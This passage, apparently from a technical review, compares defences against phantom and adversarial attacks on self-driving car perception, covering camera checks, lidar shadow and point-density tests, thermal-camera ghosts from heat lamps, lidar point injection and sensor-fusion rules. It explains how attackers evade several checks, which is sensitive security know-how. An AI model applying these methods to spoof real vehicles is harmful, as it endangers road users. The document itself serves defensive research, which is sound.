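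a(t) = f² × [c(t) − 2c(t − 1/f) + c(t − 2/f)]

Here c is the position of the box's centre, so the calculation needs three frames. An error of 1 cm in the latest position changes the result by 9 m/s² at 30 frames per second, about as much as hard braking, but by only 0.25 m/s² at five frames per second, the rate of the group's simulated videos.

PhySense then collects four kinds of evidence about what each object is:

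- Size: it compares the box's dimensions with those of known objects in each class.
- Texture: it samples eight small regions and compares each pixel with its neighbours, which gives a histogram of 256 local patterns. A set of decision trees estimates the class from these patterns.
- Behaviour: a recurrent network identifies actions such as turning left. The group trained it on 13,857 labelled examples.
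- Interactions: written rules identify relations between objects, such as a car yielding to a cyclist. Two objects count as interacting if they would soon reach the same point at nearly the same time, or if the areas in which they risk a collision overlap.

A conditional random field combines this evidence. It is a statistical model that labels connected things together instead of one at a time. Each object is a point in a graph, and a line joins any two objects that interact. The model gives every possible set of labels a total score:

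total = sum of the evidence for each object's label + sum of the weights for each interacting pair of labels

In the standard form, the probability of a set of labels is proportional to e raised to its total score, so the set with the highest total is the most probable. PhySense learns the weights from examples.

Suppose a patch has made a car look like a person, and another car is following it. The patched car's own evidence scores 1.0 for "person" and 0.9 for "car". The follower scores 1.5 for "car". The learned weight is 0.5 for two interacting cars and 0.1 for a car interacting with a person. The totals are:

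| Patched object | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Car | 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 2.6 |
| Car | Car | 0.9 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.9 |

The model labels the patched object "car", although its own evidence slightly favours "person". The detector reported a person, so PhySense raises an alarm and can suggest the correct label.

With five classes and ten objects, there are almost ten million possible sets of labels. PhySense saves time by keeping an object's label from earlier frames if it still matches the detector's label, and focuses on new objects and those whose labels don't match.

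### How PhySense did in tests

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on two datasets of real driving videos, nuScenes and KITTI, and on simulated videos from Carla. The attacks used patches and projected patterns to change the labels of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. PhySense detected more than 99% of the wrong labels and supplied the correct one in about 98% of cases. The false positive rate was between 4.8% and 5.2% on nuScenes and Carla, and zero on KITTI.

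Most of its errors were confusions between cars and trucks, so counting both as vehicles would lower the FPR. These errors would rarely change how the driver-assistance system should respond. The paper also lists a false negative rate of up to 5.6%, which is hard to reconcile with detecting over 99% of attacks on the same data.

Removing any one kind of evidence reduced the share of correct labels. Without interactions it fell from 98.3% to 88.6%, and without size it fell to 70.2%.

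The group also recorded 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3's cameras. The target cars carried printed patches or screens, or had patterns projected onto them. Accuracy was slightly lower than on the data sets because passing traffic sometimes hid the target. The screens and projections often failed outdoors in daylight, so the group ran those tests in the dark or indoors.

The group ran adaptive attacks with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful patterns. The algorithm works without gradients, which some parts of PhySense do not provide. When the search targeted the texture and behaviour evidence, 12% of the resulting patterns got past PhySense at least once, compared with 7% when it used only the final verdict. An attack on the labels carried over from earlier frames never succeeded. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more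 time and computing power could do better.

PhySense assumes that a mislabelled object still exists. A mislabelled car, for example, still takes up space, and the driver behind it still keeps a distance. This assumption fails for a phantom. The strongest evidence PhySense uses is size, which comes from a network that infers three-dimensional shape from a camera image. Nguyen and colleagues found that such networks can predict relief on a flat picture.

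Texture might help, because bricks behind a projected coat could produce patterns that do not resemble cloth. GhostBusters' surface expert uses much the same clue, and both checks fail on smooth walls. Other drivers could also provide evidence by driving straight through a projected pedestrian. However, PhySense's rules use interactions that suggest an object's class and do not check whether drivers fail to react as they would to a real person. A phantom that lasts half a second would also disappear before most drivers could react.

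### Checking the geometry

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing whether an object exists. It is designed to detect false data from cameras, lidar, GPS and other sensors by comparing that data with the geometry of the camera's pictures.

The software finds keypoints, small distinctive spots such as corners, in each frame. When it finds the same keypoint from two camera positions, it can calculate the point's location in space. It then predicts where the point will appear in the current frame and measures the distance from the prediction to the nearest match. If the scene is consistent, this distance is small.

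To detect a nonexistent obstacle, PhyScout predicts how the points inside the obstacle's box should move if they are at the distance reported by the car's perception software. The points move as predicted if the obstacle is real, but not if the box contains only background. Suppose that, in the parallax example, the software reports an obstacle 20 m ahead, but the box contains a building 60 m away. The points should move from 150 to 152.5 pixels from the centre, but they move only to 150.8.

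Xu and colleagues tested this in Carla with Apollo, an open-source driving system. They inserted a false box directly into Apollo's list of obstacles, placing it in front of the car, where the camera showed only an empty road and distant kerbs. The error rose above the alarm threshold as soon as the box appeared.

A phantom is harder to detect because it is a picture on a real surface. If somebody projects a normal-sized sign onto a wall 20 m away and the software estimates the sign's distance as 20 m, the points on the sign move exactly as predicted. PhyScout correctly finds that something is there, but what it has detected is the wall rather than a real sign.

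A phantom of the wrong size could fail the test. Suppose the sign is half the normal size, on a wall 10 m ahead and 1.5 m to the side. It looks the same as a normal sign at 20 m, so software that judges distance by size would report 20 m. If that distance were right, the points would move to 152.5 pixels from the centre, but they move to 155.2. PhyScout would in effect be checking the sign's size, which GhostBusters does not use. That check would have helped against the small signs that the Mobileye device accepted.

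A pedestrian projected flat onto the road could also fail the check, because its upper body lies farther from the camera than its feet. When the figure is straight ahead, this difference is hard to measure between consecutive frames but much clearer over a third of a second, as with GhostBusters' depth expert. Nobody has tested PhyScout with either kind of phantom, and its designers exclude very dim light, in which projections are strongest.

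The evidence about PhyScout's errors is also thin. Xu and colleagues ran each attack five times in each of five scenarios and chose thresholds that separated attacks from normal driving. In a physical test, a small robot drove indoors at 1 m/s towards stop signs, some with a pattern that hid them from the detector. PhyScout detected every hidden sign and raised no false alarms. However, at most 60 runs used normal signs, so by the rule of three the true false-positive rate could still be 5%. The attack was also the reverse of a phantom, because it made the detector miss a real object.

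The adaptive tests also differed from a phantom attack because the group was trying to raise the error, while someone projecting a phantom wants it to stay low. Raising it enough took changes to more than 62% of the keypoints in one frame, and optimised patches had almost no effect. A picture of the right size on a flat wall may keep the error low without any optimisation.

### Comparing two networks on the same frame

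The newest of these checks, from *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026), needs only one frame. It compares the output of an object detector with that of an instance segmentation network, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. An object counts as consistent if both networks give it the same label and their boxes overlap enough, for example if the shared area is at least half of the combined area.

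The check calculates the share of each network's detections that are consistent, and takes the harmonic mean of the two shares. This simplifies to:

C = 2 × number of matching objects ÷ (number from the detector + number from the segmentation network)

If the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation network reports eight, and seven of them match, C is 14 ÷ 18, or 0.78. The check flags the whole picture as manipulated if C falls below a threshold.

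Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 pictures from BDD100K, altered with small pixel changes computed to deceive one network in the pair. The area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.85 for every pair and reached 0.999 for the best. Similar networks made the best pairs. An attack on one network often disrupted the other too, but the two reported different false objects and so disagreed strongly.

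An adaptive attack that also pushed the networks towards the same answers raised the average C to 0.52, still below the 0.91 for normal pictures. The lowest AUC that Chen and colleagues report for this attack is 0.95. In a road test, a printed stop sign with an adversarial pattern fooled the detector at 25 m and 20 m, but the segmentation network still found the sign, and the check flagged the attack.

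All these attacks rely on patterns designed for a particular network, whereas a phantom is an ordinary picture of a pedestrian or sign, which both networks have learned to recognise. They would probably detect the same object in the same place, which would slightly raise C. Man and colleagues found a similar weakness in NIC, an older check for unusual activity inside a network. NIC could not detect displayed pictures of real people and signs because they cause no unusual activity.

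Even if the segmentation network rejected a phantom, the score C might hardly change. Suppose the two networks agree on ten real objects and only the detector reports an eleventh, the phantom. C is then 20 ÷ 21, or 0.95, which is higher than the average for normal pictures. The check would need to score each object separately to be useful against phantoms.

### What a split-second phantom leaves to work with

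The Tesla reliably recognised phantoms that lasted longer than 416 ms, which is about 12 frames at 30 frames per second. The following table compares this with the number of frames each check needs. VOGUES also needs several frames to check how the parts move.

| Check | Frames that must show the object | Time from first to last at 30 frames per second | Reported computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
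| GhostBusters | 2 | 33 ms | 1.2 ms per sign, in batches of 500 |
| PercepGuard | 5 | 133 ms | – |
| PhySense | At least 3 | 67 ms | 37 ms |
| PhyScout | About 3 | 67 ms | 55 ms |
| Detector and segmentation | 1 | 0 ms | 50 ms |

On these figures, every check in the table could finish before a 416 ms phantom disappears. But the figure for PercepGuard assumes 30 frames per second, and Man and colleagues trained and tested it on videos with only five. At that rate, a 416 ms phantom appears in two frames, or occasionally three, and five frames take 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 22 m.

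Feeding the same network 30 frames per second would not work, because an object's box would move only one sixth as far between frames. A car crossing a junction at 30 km/h would appear to move at walking pace, 5 km/h. The network would need training on video at the higher frame rate, and nobody has measured whether five frames are still enough when the object moves so little between them.

The 100 ms flashes that deceived the Mobileye device are a bigger problem because they last only about three frames, which is too short for PercepGuard at any tested frame rate and barely long enough for PhyScout. A car that accepts objects before the check finishes would be unprotected against these flashes, but waiting for the result would delay braking for real pedestrians.

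PhyScout proposes cancelling the action later. In the paper's comparison, Apollo took 208 ms to turn a false obstacle into a braking command, while PhyScout took about 75 ms to raise an alarm, so the car could ignore the command before acting on it. This works only if the check has received enough frames by then.

### How these checks compare with the ensemble

Most of these designs need little computing power. PercepGuard's recurrent network has 50 memory units and, in the version without velocities, about 11,000 parameters. GhostBusters has about a million parameters. PhyScout needs no graphics card and used about 8% of a desktop processor while the car was moving. PhySense ran on a powerful desktop computer, and texture was its slowest part. The detector and segmentation network together take up 350 MB, but a car that already runs both would only have to compare their results.

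The reported errors look similar at first sight:

| Check | Attacks in the test | Attacks detected | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostBusters | Projected signs at night | 99.4% | 0% on the test set |
| PercepGuard with velocities | Adaptive patches in a simulator | 99.4% | About 8% |
| VOGUES | Attacks on detection and tracking | 96.8% | 3.3% |
| PhySense | Patches and projected patterns | Over 99% | 0% to 5.2% |
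| PhyScout | False data, and hidden stop signs | All in a small test | 0% in a small test |
| Detector and segmentation | Pixel changes | AUC up to 0.999 | Depends on the threshold |

The results in these rows are not directly comparable because GhostBusters was tested on phantoms, while most of the others were tested on real objects with altered labels. The FPR is also calculated over different units. For GhostBusters, it is the share of images of real signs wrongly flagged, and for PercepGuard, the share of whole tracks. The multi-task check flags entire pictures.

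The same design can produce very different results. When Yu and colleagues ran PercepGuard on their own data, it detected 95.9% of attacks, close to the original result, but its false-positive rate was 23.3% instead of 5%. They noticed that objects sometimes went missing for a few frames and then seemed to jump, which made cyclists look as fast as cars. Split-second phantoms and busy streets would both produce such broken tracks.

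Phantoms are probably so rare that even a 3% false positive rate is far too high for a car that ignores every flagged object. Man and colleagues recommend reporting an anomaly to the planning software instead of telling it to ignore the object.

PercepGuard and GhostBusters could still complement each other, because they fail on different fakes. The speed-limit sign printed on the back of a vehicle lacks most of the evidence that GhostBusters uses. But if the car follows that vehicle at 50 km/h, the sign stays the same size in the image, unlike a roadside sign, and PercepGuard could detect this. A sign projected onto a brick wall has a normal track, but GhostBusters can use its surface to detect it.

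Combining the results of the two checks is harder. If the car rejects an object when either check flags it, it gets nearly all the false alarms of both, most of which would come from PercepGuard. If it rejects an object only when both checks flag it, it accepts the sign projected on the wall, because that sign's track is normal. A car could reduce false alarms by using PercepGuard only for objects labelled as signs, since signs rarely move, with an exception for signs on school buses.

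## Checks that use lidar and other sensors

The checks described so far rely on camera images, and most of them have trouble with a picture of the right size on a smooth, solid surface. A sensor that measures distance directly gives the car evidence that the attacker can't alter by improving the picture.

### What lidar records when a camera detects a phantom

Lidar times the echoes of its own laser pulses, so it measures the shape of the surface under a projection. If an attacker projects a pedestrian flat onto the road 20 m ahead, the lidar records ordinary road, with no points above the asphalt. A real pedestrian 15 to 20 m away has an average of 99 lidar points in the KITTI driving data, according to *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2021).

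Lidar points from the road behind the figure also help show whether it is real. A real body blocks the laser, so the ground behind it has no points, but the points behind a phantom remain. On an empty road, Hau and colleagues counted 103 ground points in a 2 × 2 m square at 20 to 25 m. At that density, a strip 0.5 m wide and 2 m long behind a real pedestrian should be missing about 26 points.

If the attacker projects a pedestrian onto a wall, the lidar records a flat surface that continues past the figure's outline. Signs are harder to check, as they are with optical flow, especially if they are fixed to a wall. But lidar also records the strength of each echo. A retroreflective sign should return a much stronger echo than plaster or brick, whatever the projector displays on the wall. This is a deduction from how the materials reflect light, and the check would not expose a fake sign made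 of retroreflective material.

### Rules for combining the sensors

A car's fusion rule determines how it handles conflicting evidence from its sensors. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes two main designs. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares the results. In early fusion, the software combines the sensor data before a single network detects objects. Other designs merge features extracted by separate networks.

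Late fusion still needs a rule for disagreements. The last column of this table assumes that a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of real pedestrians, independently of each other:

| Rule | Phantom that only the camera detects | Real object that one sensor misses | Real pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor can veto | Rejected | Rejected | 9.75% |
| One sensor is enough | Accepted | Accepted | 0.25% |
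| Features merged before detection | Depends on what the network learned | Depends on what the network learned | Depends on the network |

Letting lidar veto the camera's detections keeps the car from reacting to the phantom but nearly doubles the share of real pedestrians it misses. In effect, the veto is an authenticity check with a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, which is far too high when phantoms are rare. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian despite having radar behaved as if detection by one sensor was enough.

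Requiring two of three sensors to agree seems like a good compromise if the third sensor is reliable. If a radar also misses 5% of pedestrians, the car misses only 0.7% and still rejects a phantom that only the camera detects. If the radar misses half of the pedestrians, for example because its software discards stationary echoes, the car misses 5%, as many as with the camera alone. Majority voting also fails for speed limits, since only the camera can read them.

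A better veto would require positive evidence that the space is empty. In fog, a lidar may record nothing, and the car should not conclude from this that the road is clear. A lidar reading of the road directly behind the supposed pedestrian's feet is much stronger evidence of a phantom.

Late fusion can also match a camera detection to the wrong lidar object. In the version Khan, Islam and Hasan describe, the software projects the lidar's box into the camera image and accepts a match if it overlaps the camera's box enough, even if the lidar's object is half the size of the camera's and half as far away. An attacker could also project a sign onto a panel on a post, where the lidar would correctly report a solid object.

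A network that merges features from two sensors can still detect an object that appears to only one of them. In their study of thermal cameras, Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two networks that combine thermal and colour images. They added human-shaped ghosts to the thermal images in a driving dataset and left the colour images unchanged. One network detected a false pedestrian in up to 98.0% of cases, and the other in up to 91.1%. The researchers suggest that the bright ghosts overwhelmed the process that selects features. The results show that a strong signal from one sensor can be enough to cause a false detection, but not how a network that combines camera and lidar data would react to a projection.

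### Fake objects in lidar data

Lidar can also record objects that don't exist. These are phantoms only in the wider sense, because an attacker injects a signal into the sensor instead of showing a picture. A device by the road receives the lidar's pulse and sends back its own after a chosen delay. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, and the lidar calculates distance as half the round trip, so each extra nanosecond of delay moves the fake point 15 cm farther away.

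Shadow-Catcher checks for the empty region that a real object leaves behind it in lidar data. Hau and colleagues marked these shadows by hand in 120 KITTI scenes and found them for 597 of 607 objects, including 41 of 45 pedestrians. A fake object has a much less complete shadow because, in the lidar's usual mode, each fake point replaces only the real point along the same beam, and the attacker in the study could inject at most 200 points.

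The check first calculates where the shadow should be. Lines from the lidar past the corners of the object's box give its sides. If the lidar is at height H and the far side of an object of height h is at distance d, the length is:

shadow length = d × h ÷ (H − h)

With a lidar 1.8 m above the ground, a child 1.2 m tall at 8 m has a shadow 16 m long. The check then looks for points in the lowest 20 cm of that region. A few stray points are normal, so it weights them by position:

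weight = 0.5^(a ÷ α) × 0.5^(b ÷ α)

Here a is 0 at the start of the shadow and 1 at its far end, b is 0 on the centre line and 1 at the side, and α controls how fast the weight falls. The software rescales the average weight to a score from 0 to 1 and flags the object if the score reaches 0.2. If α is 1, a single point halfway along the shadow and halfway to the side gives a score of 0.33, and a single point 80% of the way along and 80% of the way to the side gives 0.11.

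Hau and colleagues inserted 600 fake objects (200 cars, 200 pedestrians and 200 cyclists) into KITTI scenes, 5 to 8 m in front of the car. Shadow-Catcher detected 94% of them and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. It missed fakes where the original lidar scan had recorded no ground. Most false alarms occurred when points from a larger object behind a real one fell inside the real one's expected shadow.

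These results may be optimistic because the group chose the threshold using the same scenes and took the boxes of real objects from KITTI's labels rather than from a detector, whose boxes may be less accurate.

An attacker can also inject points into a real pedestrian's shadow to make the person look fake. Shadow-Catcher therefore passes each suspicious shadow to a second classifier, which uses the number and density of point clusters. A fake object usually has many clusters of ground points behind it, while 86% of real shadows have none. Hau and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need to inject at least 200 points into an empty shadow to fool this classifier.

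Shadow-Catcher's main weakness is its range. Lidar points on the ground thin out quickly with distance, so beyond a certain distance an attacker with 200 points can replace enough of them to imitate a shadow. The group puts this limit at about 10 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, consider it difficult to inject a fake object closer than 5 m into a modern lidar. They suggest that a moving fake farther away could still make the car predict a collision and brake hard. Such a fake could stay outside Shadow-Catcher's range.

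### Comparing point density with distance

A related check tests whether an object has the right number of lidar points for its distance. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method from *Exorcising "Wraith"* (2023) judges an object's "objectness" from its point density and its distance from the lidar.

Geometry explains why this can work. The laser beams spread out, so an object at three times the distance should receive about one ninth as many. The averages that Hau and colleagues report for KITTI roughly follow this rule:

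| Distance | Points on a real car | Points on a real pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 99 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 |

A fake car made of 200 points would have only a tenth of the expected number at 5 to 10 m, but about the right number at 20 to 25 m. A fake pedestrian could have a normal density as close as 10 to 15 m. Density is therefore most useful against large fakes at close range. Real objects can also fail the test. For example, a car half hidden behind a van has fewer points than expected at its distance. These limits follow from the averages and are not a measurement of the objectness predictor's error rate, since the predictor may also learn how the points are arranged.

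### Points that persist from frame to frame

ADoPT checks whether an object in the latest lidar frame was already present in earlier ones. It works directly with the points, so it doesn't depend on a detector's boxes:

1. The software estimates how each point has moved between frames. It penalises estimates in which neighbouring points of one object move in different directions.
2. It uses these movements to shift the points from the last ten frames to where they should be now.
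3. It adds the new frame and groups nearby points into clusters.
4. It discards every cluster that contains an old point. Any cluster made only of new points may be a fake.

Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with two older checks on nuScenes data. CARLO tests whether laser beams pass through a supposedly solid object. 3D-TC2 predicts where objects should move and compares this with the detector's boxes. The results for fakes of up to 200 points were:

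| Check | Normal frames flagged | Fake cars detected | Fake cyclists detected | Fake pedestrians detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2, with the detector PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2, with the detector SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

CARLO's designers reported that it reduced the success rate of fake-car attacks to 5.5%. But when Cho and colleagues retested it, CARLO flagged normal and attacked frames about equally often, so its alarms barely helped tell them apart. They attribute this to bounding boxes that fit objects badly, especially small objects. They did not retest Shadow-Catcher, but it also starts from a detector's bounding boxes, so CARLO's result is a reason to doubt Shadow-Catcher's original score.

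ADoPT did less well against sparse fakes of up to 64 points, detecting 85.4% of them and wrongly flagging 9.3% of normal frames. It also used different clustering settings for the two attacks, although no one could know in advance which attack a car would face. Running both versions would flag between 9.3% and 13.8% of normal frames, depending on how much their errors overlap. Even a 4.5% false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm every 2.2 seconds on average for a lidar that records ten frames per second.

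ADoPT is also slow. It took 2.1 seconds to reach a result, and a car at 50 km/h travels 29 m in that time. Reducing the number of points cut the time to 0.7 seconds but kept only about 87% of the accuracy.

Cho and colleagues tested fakes that appeared in a single frame. If a fake stays in place, its points soon become part of the history that ADoPT uses for comparison. The group suggests deleting fake points as soon as the check finds them, but with a delay of 2.1 seconds, 21 more frames would arrive before the points were deleted. The check is also least reliable when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the car must brake, because the pedestrian, like a fake, consists of new points.

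### A fake that matches in two sensors

If an attacker makes the camera and the lidar detect the same fake object in the same place, comparing the two sensors' detections no longer exposes it. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes doing this with an infrared laser aimed at a surface in front of the camera and a second device that injects false points into the lidar data.

They simulated the results on 400 KITTI scenes. In each one, they chose a place 20 to 40 m ahead, inserted lidar points there and pasted a picture of a car or pedestrian at the matching position in the camera image. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5:

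| Fake object | Detected | Success rate | Mean confidence when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 of 200 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 | 83.0% | 0.56 |
| Both | 342 of 400 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

The median confidence for the detected pedestrians was also 0.56. Raising the threshold to that level would roughly halve their success rate, but the car would miss more real pedestrians.

The study doesn't establish what role the camera images played. Khan and Hasan describe a system that attaches image features to each lidar point and passes the result to PointPillars. But standard PointPillars uses only lidar data, and Khan, Islam and Hasan list it as a lidar detector in their review. The study reports no success rates for the lidar points alone or the pasted picture alone. If the points alone had also succeeded 85.5% of the time, the result would show only that a lidar detector accepts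 a good copy of an object.

To settle this, the researchers could repeat the test with only the points, only the picture, and both in different places. They could also measure how often the detector finds real objects at the same distances. If it finds about 85% of them, it detected the fakes about as often as real objects.

Khan and Hasan did not carry out a physical attack, which they acknowledge is the main limitation. Khan, Islam and Hasan point out that car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so the laser would have to be much stronger. They also estimate that the picture and its lidar points would have to appear within about 10 to 50 ms of each other. At 100 km/h, a car moves 1.4 m in 50 ms, enough to separate the two.

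The study did not test an authenticity check either. At 20 to 40 m, the fakes are beyond Shadow-Catcher's range, and 200 points are about enough to give them a normal point density. ADoPT might detect them when they first appear. Running GhostBusters on the edited images would be a poor test of how it handles a real attack, because a picture pasted from a photograph lacks the visible bricks and odd lighting that can reveal a projection.

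### False obstacles in thermal images

A cheap heat lamp is enough to create false pedestrians in a thermal image, and some of them remain after the lamp has gone.

The lasting ones come from calibration. A thermal camera corrects for slow changes in its sensor by calculating an offset for each pixel, typically every two to five minutes. The offset behaves like a moving average:

new offset = ω × latest value + (1 − ω) × old offset

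For one camera, Bhupathiraju and colleagues estimated ω at about 0.2, so each update keeps about 80% of the old value. After 31 updates, about 0.1% of the original value remains (0.8³¹). If a lamp with a human-shaped mask stays in view long enough, the camera treats its heat as sensor error and subtracts it from later images. When the car drives on, a dark human shape stays in the picture until the next calibration.

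The group put a $20 lamp at 240 °C in front of three cameras and then drove at 40 km/h for 500 m. The detectors reported a false pedestrian in at least 92%, 84% and 55% of the images, depending on the camera. But the lamp had to be very close, 50 cm from two cameras and 3 m from the third. A larger heat source would work from farther away.

The lamp can also form a ghost inside the lens, on the opposite side of the image's centre from the lamp. If the centre is at (x₀, y₀) and the lamp at (x, y), the ghost appears at (2x₀ − x, 2y₀ − y). This method needed a distance of 1 to 2 m. In a test at 2.5 km/h, it succeeded 24% to 76% of the time, depending on the detector.

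To prevent lasting false shapes, Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose that the camera stop updating a pixel's offset once the offset has risen for too many frames in a row (600 in their test). This removed the false shape, and the detector still recognised a real pedestrian who stood in view for five minutes. An attacker who knew the rule might briefly cover the lamp to reset the count.

To suppress ghosts, the camera detects very hot areas and darkens the pixels opposite them. This worked on every ghost in the group's test, but it might also darken a real pedestrian opposite a hot exhaust pipe.

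The lamp can also hide people, because extreme heat in one part of the image leaves little contrast for the rest. Ignoring the hottest values when adjusting the contrast cut the loss in detection performance from 50% to 4%.

### Sensors that vary their own signal

Lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors send out a signal and measure what returns. PyCRA, a scheme from 2015, detects injected signals by having the sensor stop transmitting at random moments. If the sensor still receives a signal after its own echoes have faded, somebody else must be sending it.

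Silencing the sensor to expose a fake signal works only if the attacker reacts too slowly. If the sensor takes its first reading 10 microseconds after the echoes fade, an attacker who notices the silence and stops within 1 microsecond leaves nothing to detect. Faster sampling helps, but an attacker can buy faster electronics too. The sensor also measures nothing during the silences, so they have to be short.

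Some newer lidars apply a similar idea by randomly varying their pulse timing or giving each pulse a recognisable pattern. An attacker who can't predict the next pulse has to wait for it, and the delay makes the fake object appear at least as far away as the attacker's device. Zhang and colleagues list both methods as defences but note that stronger attacks can still get around them.

Even a perfect test of this kind shows only that an echo came from the sensor's own signal, so a cardboard pedestrian would pass because it reflects that signal.

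An ordinary camera can't use this method on its own because it only receives light. Changing its exposure at random wouldn't help, since a steady projection gets brighter or darker in the image just as a real object does. The car would have to flash a light, as in the Ben-Gurion patent application, but at random moments. To imitate a painted sign, an attacker would then have to brighten the projection with every flash. A projector that updates 60 times a second would be too slow to copy a 5 ms flash, though faster lights exist. The check would not detect a printed fake sign, because it reflects the flash as a real sign does.

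### What an image-based ensemble adds

An ensemble such as GhostBusters and a lidar can correct each other's mistakes. Suppose one detected object in a million is a phantom, and the ensemble has a true positive rate of 99.4% and an FPR of 0.01%. Suppose also that the lidar fails to detect 5% of real pedestrians, but wrongly measures open road behind only one in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that a pedestrian the camera detects is a phantom is:

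| Evidence | Chance that it is a phantom |
|---|---|
| The ensemble flags it | 1% |
| The lidar measures open road behind it | 0.1% |
| The ensemble flags it and the lidar detects nothing | 17% |
| The ensemble flags it and the lidar measures open road behind it | 91% |

With the penalties from the earlier braking example, the car should brake as usual in the first three cases and slow gently in the fourth. Neither sensor's evidence is enough by itself. The lidar also protects a real pedestrian whom the ensemble has wrongly flagged as a phantom, because the person still blocks the laser. Heavy rain could make both checks fail together, which would put the true probability below 91%.

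The ensemble matters more for signs, because lidar and radar provide little evidence about them. It is also useful when an attacker fakes the same object for both the camera and the lidar, because the lidar then supports the false detection and the picture may be the only thing that looks wrong. But if the car brakes whenever one sensor reports an obstacle, it will still brake after the ensemble rejects the picture. To prevent this, the software would have to count a fake-looking picture as evidence against the lidar's object too, and an attacker could then project light onto a real pedestrian to make the car ignore them.

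Zhang and colleagues find that consistency checks work because many attacks are imprecise or last only a few frames. A projector aimed at a wall can hold a precise image for many frames, so an ensemble that looks for physical traces of projection can detect phantoms that these checks miss.

The two reviews give little evidence about how well any such combination works. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion. Of the 48 papers that Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed, 16 proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing it against the attack in question. A useful test would project phantoms in front of a car that has both cameras and lidar, and compare how each fusion rule performs with and without the ensemble.
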